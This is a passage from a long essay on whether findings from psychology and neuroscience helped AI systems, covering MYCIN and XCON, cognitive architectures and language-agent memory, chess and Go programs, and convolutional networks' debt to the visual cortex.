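| Physicians who treated the patients | 57.5% | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

MYCIN narrowly scored highest, with 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, compared with 50 for the best Stanford specialist. The statistical test showed that the prescribers differed overall, but not that MYCIN was better than the best specialist. The judges also disagreed with each other. In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the judges would have done, and the other four rejected it because they wanted a second drug.

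MYCIN's builders concluded only that outside experts disagreed with it no more often than they disagreed with Stanford's specialists. That is still impressive, since these specialists set a high standard.

MYCIN is weaker support for building machines from findings about cognition. The philosopher Patrick Suppes pressed the team on whether they were modelling how physicians do think or how they ought to think, and the team said neither. Psychologists had used if-then rules to model thought, and MYCIN kept the format but filled it with medical concepts. Yu and colleagues attribute its performance to detailed, current knowledge and to a systematic search that never leaves out a rare disease. The knowledge came from specialists, published cases and hundreds of hospital records, so MYCIN also drew on more experience than most physicians have.

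Nobody used MYCIN routinely on hospital wards. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of a book on the project, acknowledges that MYCIN's builders had expected physicians to adopt a program simply because it performed well. But physicians didn't want to type answers to dozens of questions, and few hospitals had a computer that could run MYCIN. The program also lacked ordinary background knowledge. It accepted a sample of amniotic fluid from a male patient when the computer scientist John McCarthy deliberately entered one.

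### XCON and the cost of upkeep

XCON was the commercial success among these programs. The Digital Equipment Corporation sold computers in so many combinations of parts that its staff had to check every order for missing cables, incompatible components and cabinets that were too small. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote XCON, first called R1, to do this work, and Digital began using it in 1980. The program usually had a rule for what to do at each step, so it needed little of the trial and error that had made GPS fail. By the mid-1980s, Digital estimated that XCON saved it about 40 million dollars a year. That estimate shows that the program was useful, but it isn't a controlled comparison with particular technicians.

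Digital kept releasing new products, and each could require new XCON rules or make old ones wrong. Elliot Soloway and colleagues reported in 1987 that XCON had over 6,000 rules and that about half changed every year. A technician might learn about a new disk drive from a memo, but a programmer had to work out which of XCON's rules the drive affected.

MYCIN's team had anticipated this problem on a smaller scale. In 1976 team member Jan Aikins wondered in an email whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without hurting the program's performance. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* explains that such changes are hard partly because the rules leave out the reasons for them and the diagnostic strategy behind their order. The builders discovered these gaps when they tried to teach students with MYCIN's rules. A rule that was good enough to act on often left out the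 intermediate steps a student needed to understand it.

### Can experts say what they know?

MYCIN's builders called knowledge acquisition the "critical bottleneck" in building expert systems. This may be because specialists are busy and interviews are slow, but a more worrying explanation is that people may not know how they reach their decisions.

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case that people can't observe the mental processes behind their choices. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, no shopper mentioned position, and almost all denied that it could have influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices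 with a plausible theory of why someone would choose that way.

Simon and the psychologist Anders Ericsson replied that people who talk while solving a problem can report what they are attending to at that moment, even if they can't explain afterwards why they made a choice. This is a reasonable defence of the think-aloud studies. It is a weaker defence of expert systems, because their builders often asked specialists to state general rules outside the context of any particular case.

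The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and later with his brother Stuart, that skill isn't rule-following. Beginning drivers follow rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, but experienced drivers respond to the whole situation without consulting the rules. If a knowledge engineer presses an expert for rules, she has to recite the ones she used as a beginner. On this view, expert systems could become competent but not expert.

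The brothers tested the idea on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. He played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at a rate of about one per second, and still held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that expert play needs little conscious calculation. But Kaplan's brain may still have applied rules he wasn't aware of, as some of the theories of mind below propose.

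Experts' first attempts at rules were often too general, so the knowledge engineers ran the program on real cases and asked the experts what it had got wrong. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that experts found it much easier to criticise a conclusion about a particular patient than to state good rules in the abstract. A specialist who can't describe her reasoning may still recognise a bad prescription and say which fact the program missed. According to van Melle, some specialists felt that writing rules had made their decisions more consistent.

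The 1979 evaluation supports this reply. A rule doesn't have to describe what happens in a physician's head to produce good prescriptions. But the test suited rules unusually well, because someone had already examined the patients and put the relevant facts into words. Dreyfus's objection is stronger in fields where most of the skill is noticing the relevant facts. The reply also doesn't make it easier to get rules from experts. The MYCIN team found that as a field became more complex, experts had less time to spend on the program, and the team had no tools for reconciling experts who used different concepts. Its best solution was to put one person in charge of the rules.

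### Soar and ACT-R

Newell came to think that psychology needed theories of the whole mind, because separate models of memory, puzzle solving and perception might never fit together. A cognitive architecture is both a theory of the mind's fixed structures and a program that implements that theory. The two best-known examples, Soar and ACT-R, both have a working memory for currently relevant information and a long-term store of if-then rules, called production rules, that respond to what is in working memory.

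Soar, which John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Newell developed in the 1980s, repeats a decision cycle. In a version that makes tea, working memory might contain the facts that someone wants tea and the kettle is empty. All the rules that match these facts fire together. Some propose actions, such as filling the kettle or fetching a cup, and others express preferences between the proposals. Soar then chooses one action, carries it out, and begins again. If the preferences don't settle the choice, Soar reaches an impasse and makes resolving it a subgoal. When it succeeds, it stores the result as a new rule so that it doesn't have to solve the same problem again. Newell used this process, called chunking, to explain why people get faster with practice, with large gains at first and smaller ones later.

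ACT-R, which John Anderson and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon, makes more detailed predictions about people. Only one rule can fire at a time, and each takes about 50 milliseconds. Facts are in a separate memory, and each has an activation that depends partly on when the person used it before:

B = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …)

Each t is the time in seconds since one use of the fact. If someone has used a phone number only once, 100 seconds ago, the sum in the brackets is 0.1. If they had also used it 400 seconds ago, that would add 0.05, raising the sum to 0.15. Other things being equal, retrieval time is inversely proportional to this sum, so someone who used the number both times should recall it in two-thirds of the time. The theory also predicts that the more facts someone learns about the same thing, the longer each takes to retrieve, and experiments have found this.

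ACT-R models have matched human response times and errors on many laboratory tasks. They are usually built to reproduce human performance, including forgetting and hesitation, so a successful model does not outperform people. McClelland (2009), in *Is a Machine Realization of Truly Human-Like Intelligence Achievable?*, observed that researchers mainly used ACT-R to model people and Soar to build working systems. One of the largest Soar systems flew simulated aircraft in American military exercises in the 1990s. It was meant to give trainees believable pilots to fly with and against, so it too aimed to match people.

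McClelland also thought that both architectures took in too little information. He describes a bridge player with an apparently easy hand who notices that an expert from another table has stayed to watch. The player infers that the hand is harder than it looks, finds the one thing that could go wrong, and guards against it. Neither Soar nor ACT-R could use such a clue unless a programmer had anticipated it.

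### Language models with a borrowed layout

A language model can use the clue about the spectator if someone writes it into the input, but on its own it keeps no record of earlier conversations once they drop out of the input. People who build agents, which are language models that take actions over many steps, have therefore returned to the older architectures. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), Theodore Sumers and colleagues proposed a layout that draws on Soar. The current input serves as working memory, and separate stores hold past events, facts and skills. In each decision cycle, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. The paper organises existing designs and doesn't test whether the layout helps.

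Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested some of these parts in 2023, with 25 characters in a simulated town. Each character kept a diary of events and retrieved entries according to how recent, important and relevant they were. It also drew general conclusions from the entries and made plans. Human raters found the characters' answers to interview questions most believable when all the parts were in place, and less believable as the researchers removed parts. They also rated the full version above crowdworkers who wrote answers in character, though the crowdworkers weren't skilled writers. A character with no record of its past will struggle with questions about it, so these results don't show that the record has to resemble human memory.

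A 2025 comparison comes closer to testing this. Prateek Chhikara and colleagues at Mem0, a company that sells memory software, asked a language model questions about long conversations. Their system extracted important facts from each conversation and retrieved those it needed, much as a person remembers the gist of a talk. It answered about 67% of the questions correctly, as graded by another model, compared with about 73% when the model was given the entire conversation. But the selective memory was far cheaper and cut the time taken by the slowest answers by about 91%. This fits Griffiths's argument about limits, because selective memory becomes worth copying when rereading everything is too slow or expensive.

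Storing skills can produce larger gains. Also in 2025, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues let models keep notes on methods that had worked, which resembles Soar's chunking. One task was the Game of 24, in which players use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. The success rate of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 10% to 99% after it wrote a short program to solve the puzzles and began reusing it. The memory let the model reuse the program, but the program solved the puzzles by searching through combinations faster than any person could.

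## Chess and Go programs, with and without human knowledge

Psychologists were studying expert chess players long before programs could beat such players. Chess is therefore a good case for checking whether programmers used those findings and whether the findings helped their programs win.

### How chess masters choose a move

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. A typical position allows thirty or more legal moves, but masters seriously examined only a few. They found better possibilities than weaker players did, and found them sooner, without looking at many more.

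De Groot also showed players a position from a real game for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters placed nearly every piece correctly. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this test with three players, from a master to a novice. They also asked the players to copy a position that stayed in view, and recorded when they glanced at it. After each glance, players tended to place a group of related pieces, such as a king and the pawns protecting it. Chase and Simon called these groups chunks.

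They then put the same pieces on random squares. Novices could recall about eight pieces from a real position, but everyone from novice to master recalled only three or four from a random one. So masters do better on real positions because they recognise arrangements they have seen before, not because they have better memories in general. Simon later estimated that a master knows about 50,000 of these arrangements. Later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards, which weakens the original result only slightly.

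In Chase and Simon's account, chess masters use familiar patterns to guide their search. A pattern suggests a move, the master imagines the position after it, and patterns in that position suggest the next move. In *A computer model of chess memory*, Gobet (1993) turned a version of this theory into a program that simulated how people recall real, random and mirror-image positions. Like most ACT-R models, the program was meant to match people's memory, and it didn't play chess.

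### Programs that searched selectively

The first chess programmers also wanted to examine only a few moves, partly because their computers were slow. In the late 1950s Alex Bernstein and colleagues at IBM wrote a program that picked seven plausible moves in each position and looked four turns ahead, two for each side. It took around eight minutes to judge the roughly 2,400 final positions. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that proposed moves to serve goals such as protecting the king or controlling the centre. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

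The difficulty was choosing the plausible moves. A program that discards the only good move once in every 50 turns has about a 55% chance of doing so at least once in a 40-move game, and one such mistake can lose the game. Masters avoid this because they recognise so many patterns, but nobody could write those patterns down for a program. The former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik spent years trying to program his own way of choosing moves, but never produced a competitive program.

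In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University replaced their chess program, which tried to pick out plausible moves, with one that examined every move to a fixed depth, skipping only those it could prove irrelevant. For example, if White has already found a move that keeps the game level, and a second move would let Black win a queen at once, the program needn't check Black's other replies to the second move. The new program was simpler and played better, and other programmers adopted the same approach.

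### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue used this kind of search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. It had 480 specialised chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put the human rate at two a second. At those rates, Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions in three minutes, and Kasparov about 360.

Deep Blue still had to evaluate the positions it reached. Its designers tried to include every consideration they found in chess books, such as king safety and pawn structure, and added others to correct known weaknesses of computers. Grandmasters helped prepare its opening moves. Hsu (1999) wrote in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* that speed was important but secondary in the chips' design.

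Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996. Before the rematch, its team both increased its speed and expanded its evaluation of positions, so we can't tell from the rematch how much each change contributed.

The human knowledge in Deep Blue, such as the strength of rooks on open files, was about chess rather than how people think. De Groot found that masters examine few moves, whereas Deep Blue examined many. Deep Blue outperformed the best human player over six games, but that win isn't evidence that findings about cognition helped.

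### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go was harder for this approach because its 19 by 19 board allows far more moves than chess, and programmers had trouble writing rules for judging who was ahead. DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks instead. One network learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. Another learned to estimate who would win. The two networks guided a search through possible continuations. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

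In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) stopped using human games for training. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. Its single network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win.

Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At each step of a simulation it chose the move with the highest value of:

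Q + c·P·√(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is how well the move has turned out in the simulations so far, N is how many times they have tried it, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B a probability of 0.1, and the first 100 simulations try A 90 times and B 10 times. With c set to 1, the second part of the formula is then about 0.07 for A and 0.09 for B. Unless A has turned out better than B, the search will switch to B, even though the network gave A a higher probability.

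If B then does well, it ends up with the most visits. After the game, the program trains the network to predict those visits and the winner. When a similar position comes up again, the network suggests B sooner, which gives the search a better starting point. Earlier Go programs had also learned from self-play, through temporal-difference learning, but had reached only a weak amateur level. Silver and colleagues attribute AlphaGo Zero's rapid and stable progress to including the search in the training.

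After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The two programs differed in more than their use of human knowledge, so the result can't be attributed to that alone. AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version, helps to separate the effects of these differences.

| | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero |
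|---|---|---|---|
| Started from human games | Yes | Yes | No |
| Used hand-designed descriptions of the board | Yes | Yes | No |
| Played out quick games to judge positions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network | Separate networks, older design | Single network, newer design | Single network, newer design |
| Specialised chips used in play | 48 | 4 | 4 |
| Result | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online | Beat Lee 100–0 and Master 89–11 |

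When Silver and colleagues trained different network designs on the same self-play games, the newer type of layer added over 600 points to the program's Elo rating, and combining the two networks added around 600 more. A lead of 1,200 Elo points means winning about 999 games in 1,000. The network design could therefore explain most of the 100–0 score, even if leaving out human games didn't help.

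Master is a better comparison because it had the same kind of network and learning method as AlphaGo Zero. It lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11, so starting from human games was unnecessary. But Master also kept the hand-designed inputs and quick playouts, and Silver and colleagues don't report how long they trained it, so the score can't show how much the human games hurt its play, if at all.

The researchers also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games from an online Go server. This network predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting to learn.

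That comparison holds the network's design constant, but the human-trained network was not trained further through self-play. The comparison shows that self-play beat imitation. Imitation also had limits in the chess networks trained on Lichess games.

AlphaGo Zero used some human knowledge. Its builders gave it the rules, a scoring system, a network structured to match the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. They also took the network's basic design from image recognition. But they used no knowledge of good play and no findings about how Go players think.

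### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from cases like these in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that make use of computation have been the most effective by a large margin over 70 years of AI research. Researchers who build in human knowledge often do better at first, because the computing power available to them is limited. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and general methods such as search and learning can use more of it. Sutton allows that the two approaches needn't conflict, but says they do in practice because time spent on one is taken from the other.

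Sutton concludes that researchers should build in methods of making discoveries, and leave out what people have already discovered.

Chess and Go support much of this. In chess, searching every move worked better than imitating human selectivity, and the strongest version of AlphaGo was the one trained without human games. Deep Blue is a less clear example because it needed both search and human knowledge. Sutton attributes its win to massive, deep search, whereas *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes the engines of its generation as relying largely on human chess knowledge. Learning took longer to replace that hand-written knowledge. By 2024 the developers of Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, had replaced its last hand-written evaluation with a neural network.

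The lesson may not extend far beyond games. The economist Brad DeLong, in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), asks which problems are enough like search and learning for the lesson to hold. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *The bitter lesson, an article about compute vs human*, points out that search needs a defined space, and that existing methods search fairly simple ones, such as the positions in a board game. Chess and Go have complete rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from every result. A successor to MYCIN couldn't learn this way, because a hospital can't try millions of prescriptions on patients.

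One could also object that the winning programs ended up playing more like masters. AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in 2018, applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess as well as Go. It examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million, and won 155 of their 1,000 games while losing six. It needed only a thousandth as many positions because its network directed the search to the moves worth examining. Chase and Simon thought patterns did much the same for a master. The 2016 paper on AlphaGo had already described the program's approach as "perhaps closer to how humans play".

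McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, which was trained without human games. They fitted simple formulas to predict each concept, such as whether a player was threatening checkmate, from the network's internal activity, and found many of the concepts this way. During training, the values the network placed on the pieces also approached those in beginners' books, and it learned these values before it learned about mobility or king safety.

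In other ways AlphaZero learned differently from people. In the earliest recorded games, human players overwhelmingly preferred to move the king's pawn first, and they gradually adopted more openings. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves about equal weight and then narrowed them down. In Go, AlphaGo Zero was late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. McGrath and colleagues also caution that finding a concept in AlphaZero's network doesn't prove that the network uses it.

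This resemblance arose independently. Silver and colleagues built on earlier work in reinforcement learning and tree search, and didn't present their method as an application of chess psychology. The resemblance is limited to broad strategy, since 60,000 positions a second is still far more than a person can examine.

Chase and Simon seem to have been right that stored patterns can make a narrow search work. But programmers who read this in 1973 still couldn't build a strong selective program, because the finding didn't tell them how to obtain the patterns. AlphaGo's builders had a way to train a network to learn the patterns, and enough computation to use it. This fits Sutton's advice, and it also suggests that a finding about cognition can correctly describe part of a solution decades before anyone can build it.

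### Playing chess without search

If skilled play depends mostly on recognizing patterns, a program should be able to play well by recognition alone. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. With search, AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5,185.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a chess network to imitate Stockfish's judgements of positions. The network doesn't search when it plays, but it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It remained weaker than Stockfish, and the researchers claim grandmaster strength only against human opponents. The network also depended on search indirectly, because it learned from judgements that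 Stockfish had produced by searching.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project based on AlphaZero's method, has networks that are stronger still without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one of them, BT4, as playing at grandmaster level. BT4 won all five games against a human rated above 2100, but five games is a small test and the opponent was well below grandmaster strength.

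Recognition can help in positions that are hard to search. In a fortress, the weaker side arranges its pieces so that the opponent cannot break through, and a program may have to search very far ahead to establish that no attack works. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example in which a network finds the only move that holds a fortress and correctly evaluates the game as a draw.

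These networks may still do some lookahead internally. McGrath and colleagues found signs that AlphaZero's network takes account of captures about to happen, even when its search is switched off. "Without search" means only that no separate procedure tries out moves, so strong play by these networks doesn't prove that recognition alone is enough.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined the network from Ruoss's group. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. The layers nearest the choice of move therefore seem to represent positions in a less human way.

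The same network is also much weaker at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Lomasov and colleagues put its rating at about 2750 in standard chess but closer to amateur level in Chess960. The masters similarly lost their advantage in remembering boards when the pieces were placed at random, without familiar patterns. But that test measured memory rather than play, and human grandmasters still play Chess960 far better than amateurs do. They can work out what to do in an unfamiliar position, which the network apparently does much less well.

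The strongest chess programs still combine learned evaluation with search, which remains useful even to programs with excellent pattern recognition. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, from a list for computer programs. These ratings aren't comparable with Lichess ratings.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

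AlphaZero might also have learned things about chess that people don't know. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tried to find such knowledge and teach it to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

They started from positions in which AlphaZero had compared several plans. For each position, they looked for a pattern of activity in its network that was stronger along the plan it chose than along the plans it rejected. They treated each such pattern as a possible concept.

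Most of the concepts weren't useful. To test them, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept. They kept a concept only if this training helped the weaker version solve new examples. They also removed concepts that could be described at least as well using patterns from human games as using patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

Each grandmaster tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

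In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness made it possible, several moves later, to give up a queen for a bishop and a knight without an immediate win. Players usually avoid such a trade because the queen is worth much more.

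The evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts is limited. The study had only four grandmasters and no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. A solution also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores partly measure agreement with the program.

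If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, part of AlphaZero's advantage came from chess knowledge that people could use but hadn't found. Its builders couldn't have copied that knowledge from human experts, however well psychologists understood those experts.

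## Image recognition and the visual cortex

Image recognition is a more promising case than chess because for years its best networks used a structure based on recordings of the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes signals from the eyes.

### From a cat's neurons to ImageNet

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. They projected light and dark spots into the animals' eyes and listened to the neurons over a loudspeaker, but heard nothing. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, describes how, after hours on one neuron, they inserted a glass slide with a black dot and the neuron fired "like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint line that the edge of the slide cast, and only when the line was at a certain angle.

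Hubel and Wiesel went on to describe two kinds of cell. A simple cell responds to an edge or bar at one angle in one small part of the visual field, called its receptive field. A complex cell also responds to one angle, but the edge can be anywhere in a somewhat larger area. They suggested that each complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle at neighbouring positions.

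In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a network that alternated layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells" modelled on the simple and complex cells of the visual cortex. It could recognise a pattern despite a change in position or a slight distortion. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used a similar layout to read handwritten postcodes. They trained their network by backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection to reduce that error.

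This kind of network became dominant in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a much larger one, AlexNet, in an annual competition to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right category for about 85% of the photographs, compared with about 74% for the runner-up.

The neuroscientist James DiCarlo credits this breakthrough to reverse engineering. In *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain* (2018), he wrote that researchers built brain-like networks "so that they had neural responses like those that neuroscientists had measured". Some did, including his own group, but AlexNet's builders trained it on category labels, not neural recordings. Neuroscientists did not report a close match between such networks and the higher visual areas of monkeys until a year after AlexNet.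 The networks' general layout came from neuroscience, but the similarity in responses seems to have emerged from training rather than by design.

### Convolution and pooling

A convolutional network stores an image as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel's brightness, and moves a small grid of weights, called a filter, across it. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds the results.

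A filter might have three rows, each with the weights −1, 0 and 1. Over a patch where every row of pixels is 2, 2, 8, each row gives −2 + 0 + 8 = 6, and the total is 18. Over a patch where every pixel is 5, the total is 0. This filter gives high values wherever the image changes from dark on the left to bright on the right, much as a simple cell responds to an edge. The grid of values it produces is called a feature map. The network learns the weights during training, so nobody has to design the filters.

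Pooling then shrinks the map, commonly by dividing it into two-by-two blocks and keeping only the highest value in each. If an edge moves by one pixel but stays within the same block, the pooled value doesn't change, which is roughly how a complex cell behaves.

Later layers apply the same two operations to the maps from earlier layers. Early filters typically respond to edges and later ones to combinations of them, such as a corner, a patch of fur or an eye.

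### The part that wasn't in the recordings

Because a network applies the same filter at every position, it has far fewer weights to learn. In an image 28 pixels square, a filter 5 pixels square fits in 24 positions across and 24 down, so the feature map has 576 values.

| How the 576 values connect to the image | Calculation | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|---|
| One filter shared by all positions | 25 weights + 1 constant | 26 |
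| A separate 5×5 filter at each position | 576 × 26 | 14,976 |
| Every value connected to every pixel | 576 × (784 + 1) | 452,160 |

A network with separate filters for each part of an image would have to learn to recognise a cat's ear in the top left and then learn it again for the top right.

According to Gershman, the recordings that inspired these networks contradict weight sharing, which requires the cells in a layer to have receptive fields that are shifted copies of one another. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel reported simple cells whose fields had different shapes, some lopsided, and ranged in size from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field. In a 1974 paper that Fukushima didn't cite, they also reported that receptive fields get larger away from the centre of gaze.

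The variety in the 1959 paper is weaker evidence against weight sharing than Gershman suggests. A convolutional layer has many filters, so differently shaped cells could belong to different feature maps. The 1974 result is harder to reconcile with weight sharing, because it means the same kind of cell changes with position.

It is also hard to see how a brain could keep its filters identical. When a computer learns from an example in one corner of an image, it updates the single stored copy of the filter. A brain would have to make the same change to thousands of separate cells. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features through Spike Timing Dependent Plasticity* calls this difficult to believe, though the brain-inspired vision model it describes shares weights too.

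Weight sharing greatly improved performance when data was scarce. In 1989 LeCun compared several small networks on handwritten digits, using 320 for training and 160 for testing. A network with local connections but no sharing classified 88.5% of the test digits correctly, and one that shared weights in both hidden layers classified 98.4% correctly. The networks also differed in number of units, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. More recently, *Locality and weight sharing shape Hebbian principal-component learning* reports that networks with more brain-like learning rules still depend on shared filters for their performance.

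A fruit fly's brain may come closer to weight sharing than a cat's. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* describes the fly's optic lobe as about as close to a literal convolutional network as biology could offer, with columns of cells repeated in a regular lattice. Flies apparently don't learn these connections from what they see, since those raised in darkness develop nearly normal visual systems. Weight sharing therefore has a counterpart in nature, though engineers didn't get the idea from flies.

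### Loosening the structure

In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer, which has much less of this structure. It cuts an image into patches, typically 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. At every layer, each patch can draw information from any other patch. The design does not treat neighbouring patches as more relevant than distant ones, so the network has to learn from examples that they are.

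When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained the Vision Transformer on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, it was a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks. When they trained it first on about 300 million images, it matched or beat them. We would expect this from Griffiths's argument about limits, because convolution supplied an inductive bias that helped when examples were scarce, and more data could replace it.

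Vision transformers still share weights, applying the same ones to every patch, although this contradicts Hubel and Wiesel's recordings. They are mostly no longer restricted to small receptive fields, which Hubel and Wiesel did observe.

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers as the dominant design in computer vision. But in 2022, researchers at Meta and Berkeley showed that an updated convolutional network could compete with transformers of similar size. Convolution, the structure borrowed from the visual cortex, seems to have been a very good starting point that engineers no longer need.

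### What "better than humans" meant

*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that 29 of the 38 teams had an accuracy above 95% by the time the ImageNet competition ended in 2017. The human accuracy usually used for comparison was also about 95%, and it came mostly from one person's results.

That person was Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student at Stanford. He practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, choosing five of the 1,000 categories for each. The right category was missing from his choices 5.1% of the time. A second person, who had practised less, had an error rate of 12%. Many of Karpathy's mistakes involved closely related species or breeds, as ImageNet has more than 100 categories of dog. In other cases, he hadn't realised that the right category was on the list. A network trained on over a thousand labelled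 examples of each category has a clear advantage here, which comes from that training rather than from better vision.

The original test also marked some correct answers wrong. If a photograph showed a desk with a laptop on it, only one of the two might count as correct. In 2020 Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues published a year-long experiment in which five trained people took a version that accepted every correct label. Only the latest networks matched the best of the five, and people were still better at recognizing inanimate objects. People also did just as well on a newly collected set of similar photographs, whereas every network did worse.

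Networks have improved since. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) tested hundreds of networks on this version. Of these, 111 scored within the margin of error for human accuracy and four scored above it. Those four outperformed people in the sense used here, but the comparison group was only five people, and the task was to sort still photographs into a fixed list of categories. It didn't test whether a network can judge what is happening in a scene, or recognise a chair that someone has tipped over in a dark room.

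A high score also doesn't show which features of the image a network uses. In one test that Bowers and colleagues describe, researchers gave the outline of a cat the texture of elephant skin. People called it a cat, but the networks tended to classify it by texture. In another, researchers marked the training photographs with pixels that indicated the right category. The networks learned to use these pixels and ignored the objects, even when the mark was a single pixel that a person could hardly see.

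### Adding a more accurate visual cortex

If a loose copy of the cortex helped, a more accurate one might help more. Dapello, Marques, DiCarlo and colleagues (2020) tested this with a network called VOneNet in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*.

Dapello and colleagues wanted to fix a known weakness of convolutional networks. An attacker who knows a network's weights can calculate tiny changes to an image that people can't see but that make the network classify a panda as a gibbon. Ordinary blur and noise also affect networks more than people. The team noticed that networks whose responses better matched those of the primary visual cortex, or V1, also resisted such attacks better.

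The researchers therefore replaced the first layers of standard networks with a simulation of V1 that doesn't change during training. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) explains that the simulation has 512 channels, half modelled on simple cells and half on complex cells. They drew the filters' angles, sizes and levels of detail from the ranges neuroscientists had measured in real cells. They also added random variation, because a real neuron responds slightly differently each time it receives the same input.

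On a combined test of attacks and common kinds of image damage, VOneNets outperformed the networks they were built from by 18% and the best existing defences by 3%. They kept most of their accuracy on ordinary photographs. Dapello and colleagues also removed parts of the simulation and concluded that all of them contributed.

This is the most direct use of a neuroscientific finding in this section, and it includes an ablation. But one reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, remained somewhat sceptical because nobody could clearly explain why the simulation made networks harder to fool. Later experiments give some reason for that scepticism.

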